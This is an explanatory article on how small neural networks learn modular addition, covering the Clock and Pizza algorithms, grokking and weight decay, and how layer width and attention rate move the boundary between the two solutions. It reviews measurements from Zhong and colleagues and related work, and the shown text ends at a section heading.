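# How layer width and attention strength change which solution a neural network learns

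## What it means for a network to learn one solution rather than another

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training sets those weights so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. Many settings of the weights can do this equally well, and some of them amount to different methods of computing the output from the input. Which method a network learns depends on the data and the training rule. It also depends on how many units the network's layers have and how much of the computation goes through a component called attention.

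The best-known evidence comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem, adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Many of the networks learned one of two procedures, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza. Which of the two a network learned depended on layer width and attention strength.

### Adding on a clock face

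Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps round. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), where 12 is the modulus. The task is useful because every possible input can be listed. Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59, so each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 58, and there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs. They drew 80% of the pairs at random (about 2,785) as the training set and held back the other 20% (about 696) as a test set, which they call a validation set.

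The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, not as a quantity, so nothing in the input marks 8 as the number after 7. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared the task to a Sudoku, since the network has to fill in the blanks of a table of these symbols. For a prime p, addition modulo p − 1 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo p are therefore the same task for the network, because renaming the symbols turns one into the other.

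The network represents each symbol as an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes during training, like its other weights. If the network learns to use the order of the integers, that order must appear somewhere in the learned weights, and the embeddings are the natural place to look. In many trained networks, the embeddings form a circle when plotted in the right plane.

### The parts of a small transformer

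Most of the networks in question are one-layer transformers, much smaller versions of the networks behind chatbots. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes every part of one. Its input is three tokens: the two numbers and an equals sign. Each token becomes an embedding of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then mix the tokens. For each input, a head computes positive attention weights that sum to one and uses them to form a weighted sum of the tokens' linearly transformed embeddings. This is the only step at which information moves between tokens. The mixture at the last token goes on to a feed-forward layer of 512 hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final linear step gives every possible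 answer a score, called a logit, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

Almost all of this computation is adding and rescaling. The exceptions are the ReLU units and the attention weights. The attention weights depend on the input and multiply other quantities that also depend on it. If an experimenter fixes these weights at a constant, the attention layer does little more than add the embeddings together, and only the ReLU units do anything other than add and rescale. "Attention strength" means how much a network's output depends on learned, input-dependent attention. In the modular-addition experiments, it is expressed as an attention rate, a number from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (fully learned attention).

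"Width" means the number of units in a layer, and networks usually have several layers, so a claim that wider networks tend to learn some solution means very little unless we know which layers were widened. Zhong and colleagues use a single number, d, to set the embedding length (d), the size of each of four attention heads (d/4) and the number of feed-forward units (4d). Doubling d from 128 to 256 doubles all three, so comparing networks with different values of d can't show which of them mattered. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) varies a width that sets the embedding length in a network without attention. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes a network without learned embeddings, where the only width is that of one hidden layer, fixed at 256 units.

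### A table or a rule

At one extreme, a network could get all 2,785 training pairs right with a lookup table that has an entry for each pair. At the other, it could use a rule that computes the sum. The table has no entries for the 696 held-back pairs, so guessing would get about 12 of them right (one in 59), while the rule would get them all right. A memorising solution fits the training examples but fails on unseen ones, whereas a generalising solution fits the training examples and is also correct on unseen examples from the same task.

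Some solutions fall between these definitions. A lookup table that stores 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 under the same entry contains no arithmetic. Yet with 80% of the pairs in the training set, it would be right on roughly four in five of the unseen ones, because their mirror images are usually in the table. A decent test score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rule, at least on a symmetric task with this much training data.

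A network can also contain both solutions. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats memorising and generalising as two circuits inside one network, with the logits from each added together. Its simplest model has two fixed tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct on the training set but confidently wrong elsewhere, and training only adjusts how heavily each table counts. Which circuit ends up dominant depends on efficiency, meaning how large a logit a circuit produces for a given overall size of its weights.

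Efficiency matters because of **weight decay**, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights. In the version Varma and colleagues write down, training minimises the error on the training examples plus α·½‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets how strongly that size is penalised. Between two solutions that fit the data equally well, training therefore favours the one with smaller weights. A memorised table needs another entry for each new training example, while a rule stays the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorising takes smaller weights and above which the rule does. This size should not depend on the amount of weight decay, as long as there is some. Varma and colleagues predicted from this that a network which had already generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough subset of the data,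 and then observed this happening.

A **seed** is the random starting point of a training run, and changing only the seed can change the outcome. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained very small networks on addition modulo 10, using ten seeds per setting. With no weight decay, 20% of runs reached the generalising solution. With a decay of 0.1, 90% did, and with a decay of 1.0, none did, because the penalty prevented the network from learning anything. The answer to a question like "which solution does this architecture learn?" is therefore a proportion of runs, and a single run gives little evidence of what that proportion is.

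**Grokking** is generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues found it in 2022. In their main example, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible pairs. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand steps, but its accuracy on unseen pairs took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. Nanda and colleagues then studied what happens in between, using addition modulo 113 and 30% of the pairs. Their network had memorised the training set by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Over the next 8,000 epochs, the general rule formed in the weights while the test error stayed flat. They could tell because the finished rule relies on a few wave-like components in the output, and deleting those components began to harm performance on the training set well before test accuracy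 changed. Test accuracy jumped only at the end, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

The evidence on whether grokking needs weight decay is mixed. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation (any rule that discourages complicated solutions). *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) likewise reports that runs without decay did not generalise within its training budget. But Power and colleagues' million-step example of grokking used no weight decay. Decay probably makes grokking faster and much more reliable, though grokking can sometimes happen without it.

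The delay also depends on how much of the table the network trains on. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the pairs, because its models generalise without the delay when they train on more. Zhong and colleagues chose a small modulus and used 80% of the pairs to make training faster. They were interested in which solution a network ends up with, much more than in when it gets there, so grokking is mostly irrelevant to their experiment.

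### Control parameters, order parameters and sharpness

Researchers describe such changes in terms borrowed from physics. An iron magnet loses its magnetisation when heated past a certain temperature. Here temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies, and magnetisation is the order parameter, the measured quantity that distinguishes the two states. With two control parameters, researchers can map which state usually occurs at each combination of values, and the phase boundary is the line on that map where the usual state changes. For a network, the control parameters are quantities such as width, attention rate, weight decay or the amount of data, and the state is the solution that training reaches.

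A good order parameter is harder to find than a control parameter. *Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of both. It analyses a mathematical model of a single attention step over stored training examples, each a corrupted copy of a pattern that the model never receives. The control parameter of most interest here is the inverse temperature β, which sets how tightly the attention weights concentrate on the closest match. Two order parameters distinguish the outcomes: the output's overlap with the uncorrupted pattern, which equals one when the model has generalised perfectly, and its overlap with the nearest training example, which equals one when the model has returned a stored example. In trained networks, the order parameter may have to be measured inside the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures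 several from the attention patterns, including how much the first attention layer attends to the immediately preceding item in a sequence.

Papers in this area often use the word "sharp", which calls for some caution. In physics, a perfectly abrupt transition requires an idealised system of infinite size, and the change is more gradual in any finite system, including a network with 128 units per layer. "Sharp" can reasonably mean that, across many seeds, the share of runs ending in a given solution goes from nearly none to nearly all over an interval of the control parameter that is short compared with the range tested. A stronger claim would be that this interval keeps shrinking as the network grows.

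Checking even the modest version takes a fine grid of settings and many seeds at each one, and experimenters with a fixed budget tend to sacrifice one for the other. Kataria tested four values of weight decay, each roughly three times the last, and ran most settings with a single seed. He calls the boundary sharp because the share of networks that generalise climbs from under 60% to over 95% within a threefold change, but his grid was too coarse to show a narrower transition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports a much finer grid of 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, with neighbouring values of weight decay only about 7% apart. All of those runs use the same seed, so they show very precisely where the outcome changes for that one starting point, but not how likely each outcome is from any other.

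### Two kinds of transition

A performance transition is a change of solution that shows as a jump in test accuracy. Accuracy can then serve as the order parameter, with chosen thresholds separating the solutions. Kataria says a network has memorised when training accuracy passes 99% and generalised when test accuracy passes 95%. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* uses a 90% threshold for both and adds two categories: runs that fitted the training data and later lost the fit, and runs that never fitted it. These choices are conventions, and changing them can shift a boundary slightly.

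A representational transition is a change in a network's internal algorithm that leaves its accuracy unchanged. Test scores can't detect it, so one has to measure how the network computes. Zhong and colleagues state that their transition is of this kind, since Clock and Pizza both give perfect accuracy but compute the answer differently. They discarded every run that scored below 100% on the held-back pairs after 20,000 epochs, so the networks on both sides of their boundary generalise. Their result is therefore not evidence that width or attention pushes a network towards memorising.

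Both kinds of change can occur in the same network. A jump in test accuracy requires a change inside the network, but much can change internally while test accuracy stays flat, as it did for 8,000 epochs before grokking.

Researchers have tied both width and attention strength to both kinds of transition, but in different experiments whose results are not interchangeable. The representational evidence starts with Zhong and colleagues, who varied width and attention strength together. For performance, width had only a weak effect in Kataria's attention-free networks, mainly on timing, with doubled width bringing generalisation about 1.2 times sooner. For attention, Alemanno calculates that at low β the pattern is lost among all the others, at intermediate β the model recovers it, and at high β the model returns a stored example. That result is mathematics checked by simulation, and in the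 central model the stored examples take the place of trained weights.

*Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) found that bypassing attention in the deeper blocks of two language model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, prevented them from reproducing memorised text without impairing their general abilities. This shows that reproducing memorised text depends on attention in those blocks. But the models were already trained, so the experiment doesn't show which solution they would have learned if their attention had been weaker from the start.

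## Dissecting single networks: the Clock and Pizza algorithms

Clock and Pizza both represent each number as a point on a circle, but they combine two points into an answer differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes Clock as adding the points' angles and Pizza as adding the points as vectors.

For a modulus p, a whole number k, called the frequency, determines where each number sits on the circle. The number a sits at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its point is (cos wa, sin wa). An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour takes up 30°. Other frequencies put the same numbers round the circle in a different order. With p = 59 and k = 17, for example, consecutive numbers sit 17 places apart. The arithmetic still works, because adding 1 always turns the point by the same angle.

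### Adding the angles

To add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour face, Clock adds their angles, 240° and 180°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2.

A network has no direct access to angles. It has coordinates, and it can get the coordinates of the summed angle from two school identities:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

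The points for 8 and 6 are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Putting these into the identities gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. Each term on the right-hand side is the product of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b, so Clock needs multiplication. Learned attention can perform this multiplication, which is impossible with only adding and rescaling.

The last step turns the result into a score for every possible answer c. The network multiplies the coordinates of the summed angle by those of the point at angle wc and adds the two products, which gives the Clock logit:

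Q(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and less for every other c. With 59 possible answers on one circle, the runner-up scores 0.994, so a little noise could change the outcome. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because an answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If we add up the Clock logits for k = 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the runner-up 1.94.

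Nanda and colleagues discovered this algorithm in their grokked transformer, which used a small set of such frequencies, and Zhong and colleagues later named it Clock. The same idea seems to carry over to multiplication. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime are all powers of a single number, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned this shortcut. Its embeddings look like a mix of every frequency when the numbers are in their usual order, but only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are ordered by exponent.

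### Averaging the points

Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead of multiplying. For 8 and 6 the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, so the answer is again 2.

This works because of another pair of identities, which turn a sum of cosines or sines into a product:

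midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction depends on half the sum, so doubling its angle recovers the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference between the inputs. Here the distance is cos 30°, or 0.87.

The factor in front can be negative, in which case the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre from the half-sum angle. This doesn't affect the result, because adding 180° to an angle adds a full turn to its double. For example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 lies at 30° and the one for 9 + 5 lies at 210°, and both angles double to 60°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on a single line through the centre, and each of the other answers has its own line. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite pizza slices, which gives the algorithm its name.

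After the doubling, the network scores the possible answers as in Clock. The Pizza logit is

Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock logit. The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest. It does shrink all the scores, which narrows the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

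### The trouble with opposite numbers

The gap disappears when the two numbers sit opposite each other on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle. This happens with 1 and 7, and also with 2 and 8. The correct answers are 8 and 10, but the centre has no direction, so every answer gets a score of zero in both cases.

With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. On the k = 17 circle, 30 and 4 have a midpoint only 0.03 from the centre. Additional circles help because the two numbers are further from opposite on them. Their midpoint is 0.53 from the centre on the k = 3 circle and 0.34 on the k = 44 circle. Adding the three Pizza logits gives the correct answer, 34, a score of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.82, so the network can solve this pair, but by a much smaller margin than most others.

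Zhong and colleagues found a further remedy in their trained networks. Alongside a Pizza circle there was often a second circle with twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency on a clock face makes each hour 60°, so 1 and 7 both land on 60° and so does their midpoint. The network reverses the sign, which moves the result to 240°, and reads that off the original face as 8. For 2 and 8, the midpoint at 120° becomes 300°, which is 10. Written out as a logit, the accompanying circle contributes

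−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w still belongs to the main circle. For opposite numbers this supports the correct answer at full strength. For numbers less than a quarter-turn apart it counts against the correct answer, so it is only useful as a correction.

The correction mattered little in the trained network. The accompanying circles alone gave 16.7% accuracy, and removing them left the network at 99.7%. They seem to matter more early in training. Removing one from a network trained for only 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to compensate for the opposite pairs and that weight decay later prunes them.

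### How a layer of ReLU units doubles an angle

Pizza still has to double an angle, using units that can only add, rescale and cut off negative numbers. Two such units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and absolute values are nearly enough, because of a convenient approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides are equal at 0°, 45° and 90° and differ by at most about 0.17 in between. So for a midpoint (x, y), |x| − |y| approximates the midpoint's distance from the centre times the cosine of the doubled angle. The corresponding formula for the sine is (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, the two formulas give 0.32 and 0.61, a point in the direction of 63°. The nearest hour is 2, so the approximation is good enough.

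Trained networks use more units than this. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a simple Pizza network with no attention and two hidden layers. They found that 44 hidden units were used for its largest circle, and the combined output of those units closely followed a cosine of the doubled angle. Most hidden units were used for only one circle, so the circles hardly interfered with one another. The second layer's ReLU was unnecessary, since removing it kept accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the error.

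Plotting the output of 44 units shows that they double the angle, but not why their weights do this. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained this by treating the feed-forward layer as calculating the area under a curve. They studied one-layer transformers with constant attention and 512 hidden units, trained on addition modulo 59. Each hidden unit responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in one particular direction, set by an angle φ (its input phase). Another angle, the output phase, sets which answers the unit supports. In the main network they studied, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase.

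That pattern matters because of the following identity:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full turn. The left-hand side is the total contribution of an imaginary layer with a unit at every possible phase, and the right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real layer has a limited number of units, which in the main network were spread roughly evenly round the circle. Each acts as one rectangle in an estimate of the area, with its weights setting the rectangle's width.

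The shortcut with absolute values is the crudest version of the same calculation. Four units with phases at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° add up to exactly |cos t| − |sin t|, and more units make the estimate more accurate. This suggests one way a wider feed-forward layer could favour Pizza, but Yip and colleagues kept the width fixed, so they didn't test this.

In the main network, the sum over units differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every input. That limit is much looser, at 48% to 70%, but because it is below 100%, it shows that the integral captures part of what the layer does. They then trained 150 more networks from other seeds. In 100 of the 151, every hidden unit had the same main frequency going in and coming out. The doubling of the phase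 held closely at every frequency in 78 of those 100, but the phases were spread roughly evenly round the circle in only 54. At most about a third of the 151 networks therefore fit the full account, though many of the others fit parts of it.

### Three measurements and their ideal values

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail, one with constant attention and the other with ordinary learned attention. Both learned circular embeddings and solved the task. Analyzing them by hand was slow, so Zhong and colleagues turned the differences they found into measurements that a program could apply to any network.

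**Gradient symmetricity** concerns how a score changes when the network's embeddings change slightly. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is a list of these rates of change, one for each number in the embedding. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the program computes one gradient for each input's embedding and compares their directions using cosine similarity (sim), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Gradient symmetricity is the average:

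s = average of sim(∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E_a, ∂Q(a, b, c)/∂E_b)

where E_a and E_b are the two embeddings and the average runs over 100 random choices of a, b and c.

The following gradient similarities for an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza are derived from their logit formulas, not measured. In an ideal Clock, the gradient for the first input points at angle w(c − b) and the gradient for the second points at angle w(c − a). The angle between them is w(a − b), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)). This is 1 for identical inputs and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages to exactly 0 over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are identical and their average similarity is 1.

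The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard network scored 33.36%. The higher score is weaker evidence than it looks, because constant attention first adds the two embeddings together, apart from a direct connection that carries one of them past the attention layer. This makes the network's gradients nearly symmetric whatever it learns. The lower score is well above the ideal Clock's 0%, and sampling 100 triples would shift that by only about 7 percentage points either way. The standard network must therefore respond to its two inputs more similarly than a pure Clock would.

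**Distance irrelevance** looks only at the score the network gives to the correct answer. Call this score L(a, b). The program groups the pairs by the difference between the inputs, works out how much L varies within each group, and compares that with how much it varies overall:

q = (average standard deviation of L among pairs with the same difference) ÷ (standard deviation of L over all pairs)

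An ideal Pizza gives the same score to every pair with a given difference, so the top of the fraction is 0 and q = 0. An ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same score, so both parts of the fraction are 0 and q is undefined. Real networks always have some imperfections, and q then reflects them. If the imperfections are unrelated to the difference between the inputs, q is close to 1.

The constant-attention network had a distance irrelevance, q, of 0.17, and the standard network had 0.85. Squaring these figures shows that the difference between the inputs can account for roughly 97% of the variance in the correct scores at most in the constant-attention network, and 28% at most in the standard one. Because q is a ratio, it doesn't measure how much the correct scores vary. A network whose correct scores barely change can still have a low q if those small changes follow the difference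 between the inputs. A high q also doesn't show that a network uses Clock, since random scores would produce one too.

**Circularity** checks whether the embeddings form circles in the first place, without which neither formula applies. It uses principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Each component assigns one value v_j to each number j, and for a circle these values trace out a wave. The measurement finds the single wave that accounts for the largest share of each component's variation:

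circularity = average over the first four components of max over k of 2|Σ v_j e^(2πijk/p)|² ÷ (p Σ v_j²)

An ideal circle scores 1, whether the network uses Clock or Pizza. Embeddings whose component values rise in a straight line from 0 to 58 would score 0.61, and a component split evenly between two frequencies would score 0.5. Zhong and colleagues count a network as circular if it scores at least 0.995, and both of the networks they dissected scored about 0.998.

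| Measurement | Ideal Clock (derived) | Ideal Pizza (derived) | Standard attention (measured) | Constant attention (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | no value (0/0) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Circularity | 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

When the first two measurements gave conflicting results, Zhong and colleagues used low distance irrelevance to identify Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out Clock. They treated distance irrelevance from 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clock. They then applied the measurements to many more networks.

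### Keeping one circle at a time

The most convincing evidence for Pizza comes from changing the trained network and checking whether it fails where the algorithm should fail. Zhong and colleagues replaced the embeddings with versions that kept only two principal components, and so only one circle, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They call this circle isolation.

With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of all pairs right. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected from Pizza when the two numbers are nearly opposite on that circle. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. (Zhong and colleagues report 99.7% for its three main circles without their accompanying ones, and they don't explain the gap.) The standard network's accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between the inputs, and with three circles it reached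 100%.

After isolation, the standard network's correct scores varied with the sum of the inputs, whereas the ideal Clock formula makes them constant. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but reads off the answer imperfectly, so all pairs with the same sum share the same error. If so, these imperfections push distance irrelevance towards 1.

Zhong and colleagues also tracked a network with full attention during training. A Pizza-like pattern appeared early and gradually faded. A network that ends up with Clock may therefore have passed through something like Pizza first, which matters when comparing networks whose training stopped at different points.

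### Why a good fit is not enough

Zhong and colleagues then compared the constant-attention network's logits with the two formulas, one circle at a time. There are 59³ (205,379) logits, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer. On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The wrong formula explains 75% of the variance, which would usually count as a decent fit. To check how well a wrong formula can fit, *Grokking Can Be Steered* generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted the other formula to them. The wrong formula explained 81% of the variance in both cases.

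The two formulas overlap because they differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which has an average of 2/π and an average square of ½. They therefore share (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or 0.81, of their variance. The Clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variance in a perfect Pizza network's logits, so the 75% that Zhong and colleagues found is no evidence of a partial Clock, and the 99% is the informative figure. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula and found that it explained 80% of a network's logits would have learned very little about which algorithm the network used.

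A better test is to fit the Clock terms first, then add the Pizza terms and measure how much the fit improves. The fit improved by 0.19 on artificial Pizza logits and by 0.001 on noise. For the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, it improved by at most 0.0012, whichever method had trained them. These networks had no attention and two hidden layers of 256 units, and were trained on addition modulo 31. Their distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990.

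These figures are strong evidence that the networks did not use Pizza, but the evidence that they used Clock is less complete. Random scores would also give a distance irrelevance of about 0.98 at this modulus, and the Clock terms explained between 0.42 and 0.90 of the variance, depending on the training method. However, for the two training methods in the paper's main comparison, the fitted Clock terms alone classified every unseen pair correctly. The networks had no attention, so they must have combined their inputs some other way. They received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, and Zhong and colleagues had seen very high distance irrelevance in one of their own networks with that design. They described that network's logit pattern as similar to Clock's but not the same, and did not explain it.

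Yip and colleagues faced the opposite puzzle. Their main network had constant attention and a hidden layer that doubled angles, so its logits should have followed the Pizza formula. But the Clock formula fitted them better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86% for Pizza. To find out why, they split each ReLU into two parts, using ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. As expected, the Pizza formula fitted the logits from the absolute-value part better, explaining 99% of the variance against 85% for Clock.

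Yip and colleagues trace the difference to weaker secondary frequencies in the hidden units. Most units had a main frequency and a weaker one at twice that frequency, which contributed a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)). This term has the same form as the contribution of an accompanying circle. It compensates for the weak Pizza logits of opposite pairs, and it can also make the logits depend much less on a − b. With δ = w(a − b), the Pizza factor |cos(δ/2)| is approximately 0.64 + 0.42 cos δ − 0.08 cos 2δ. If the secondary term cancels the cos δ part, the remaining factor is almost constant, and the result is practically a Clock logit.

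Weight decay may also explain why the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues kept such a strong dependence on the difference between its inputs. They trained with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay prunes the accompanying circles, as Zhong and colleagues conjecture, the lighter penalty would have left more of the correction in place in Yip and colleagues' network. No one has tested this by varying weight decay alone.

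A network can therefore average points and double angles, as Pizza does, and still produce scores that look like Clock's. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks to argue that Clock and Pizza are low-level variants of the same algorithm.

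## Varying width and attention rate together in modular addition

Of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, one had constant attention and the other had fully learned attention. To find out where networks switch from one algorithm to the other, they trained many networks with attention between these extremes, at one width and then over a range of widths. They classified the results automatically, using distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity.

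### Turning attention down

In a standard transformer, each attention head computes a matrix M of attention weights, and each row of M sums to one. Zhong and colleagues replaced M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention. At α = 0 every weight is 1, whatever the inputs.

These networks receive only two tokens, a and b, and give their answer at the second one. Each head therefore has just one learned weight that matters, the weight m that it gives to a, and the weight on b is 1 − m. If x_a and x_b are the two embeddings and V is the head's linear transformation, some rearranging shows that the head's output is

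V[(1 − α/2)(x_a + x_b) + α(m − ½)(x_a − x_b)]

Pizza needs the sum x_a + x_b. The other term is the product of m and the difference between the embeddings, both of which depend on the inputs. Clock needs a product of this kind, and α scales it. At α = 0.1, a head needs a V ten times as large as at α = 1 to get the same product, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

A low attention rate makes Clock difficult to learn, but the network can learn Pizza at any attention rate. A head that always attends equally to both tokens has m = ½, so the product vanishes and only the sum remains. This is easy to learn because m is ½ whenever the weights that compute attention are zero, and weight decay already pushes them towards zero.

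### The sweeps

All the networks learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the pairs. Zhong and colleagues trained them for 20,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the error gradient. The learning rate was 0.001 and the weight decay was 2, so the decay shrank every weight by 0.2% at each step.

They ran three sets of experiments, drawing α at random between 0 and 1 each time:

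- one-layer transformers with width 128;
- one-layer transformers with width drawn from 32 to 512;
- transformers with two, three or four layers and width 128.

They drew the widths on a logarithmic scale, so a run's width was as likely to fall between 32 and 64 as between 256 and 512. "Width" here is the number d, which sets the embedding length, the head size and the number of feed-forward units together. From d = 32 to d = 512, each of the four heads grows from 8 dimensions to 128, and the feed-forward layer grows from 128 units to 2,048.

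Random sampling covers the plane of widths and attention rates well, but each run has a different combination of the two, so no setting is run with more than one seed. We can estimate how often a given setting leads to Pizza only from runs at nearby settings.

### Where Pizza gives way to Clock

At width 128, networks mostly learned Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. In wider networks, the changeover happened at higher attention rates, so near the boundary, widening a network while keeping its attention rate fixed tends to switch it from Clock to Pizza. Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary as almost linear.

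These results cover only networks with circular embeddings. Most of these networks had either low gradient symmetricity, which suggests Clock, or low distance irrelevance, which suggests Pizza. Networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had gradient symmetricity close to 1, so the two measurements agreed in this respect.

Zhong and colleagues located the boundary with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome from one or more variables. With two variables and no further terms, this method always fits a straight line, so only the scatter of the runs around that line can show whether the boundary is actually straight. Predictions for networks wider than those in the sweep also differ greatly depending on whether the boundary is straight against width or against the logarithm of width. If it is straight against the logarithm, every doubling of width moves the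 changeover by the same amount, whereas if it is straight against width itself, going from 256 to 512 moves the changeover eight times as far as going from 32 to 64.

To fit the line, they classified runs by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. But the typical range they give for Pizza ends at a distance irrelevance of 0.4. A network that scores 0.5 is therefore a typical Clock by their ranges but falls on the Pizza side of the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 would probably move the boundary to lower attention rates, since fewer networks would count as Pizza. The overall pattern probably wouldn't change, but the exact position of the line is less meaningful because it probably depends on the cut-off.

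Another problem with using gradient symmetricity to find this boundary is that constant attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric whatever the network learns. Some of the change in this measurement is therefore a direct effect of α and would occur even if "Clock" and "Pizza" were poor descriptions of what the networks learn. Distance irrelevance is better evidence because constant attention doesn't determine it.

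### Why would width favour Pizza?

Zhong and colleagues attribute the boundary to the balance between attention and the linear layers. A high attention rate makes attention more prominent and leads to Clock, while a low rate makes the linear layers more prominent and leads to Pizza. Widening the network makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is a single number regardless of the dimension of the vectors it multiplies.

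The idea that attention's capacity falls behind the feed-forward layer's as width grows has some merit. With four heads and two tokens, attention supplies four learned numbers for each pair of inputs at any width, while the feed-forward layer has sixteen times as many units at d = 512 as at d = 32. But attention also gains from width, because each head has more dimensions with which to compute its attention weights, so those weights can depend on the inputs in more complicated ways. And if capacity meant the number of trainable parameters, attention wouldn't fall behind at all. Leaving out the constant terms, attention has 4d² parameters and the feed-forward layer has 8d², so the ratio is one to two at every width.

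Zhong and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. A proper test would widen only the feed-forward layer or change only the number of heads. Without such a test, other effects of width could also explain the moving boundary. For instance, more ReLU units can double an angle more accurately, which would help Pizza even if attention lost nothing. Wide and narrow networks also trained somewhat differently, because the learning rate was the same at every width. AdamW moves each weight by a roughly similar amount per step, so a wide layer's output can change more in one step than a narrow layer's.

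A side experiment by Zhong and colleagues gives their explanation some support. They trained several designs without attention, with 256 units in each layer. Networks that passed the sum of the two embeddings through two hidden layers instead of one had lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity, so they were more Pizza-like. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra linear layer could explain this.

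The same experiment also showed that the balance between attention and linear layers can't fully explain which solution a network learns. One design joined the embeddings end to end instead of adding them. Its networks generally had very high distance irrelevance and were more likely to be non-circular, even though they had no attention and only one hidden layer. Another design gave the two inputs separate embeddings but still added them, and its results were roughly the same as with shared embeddings. The difference therefore came from joining the inputs instead of adding them, a choice that is separate from width and attention rate.

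### A Pizza network with full attention

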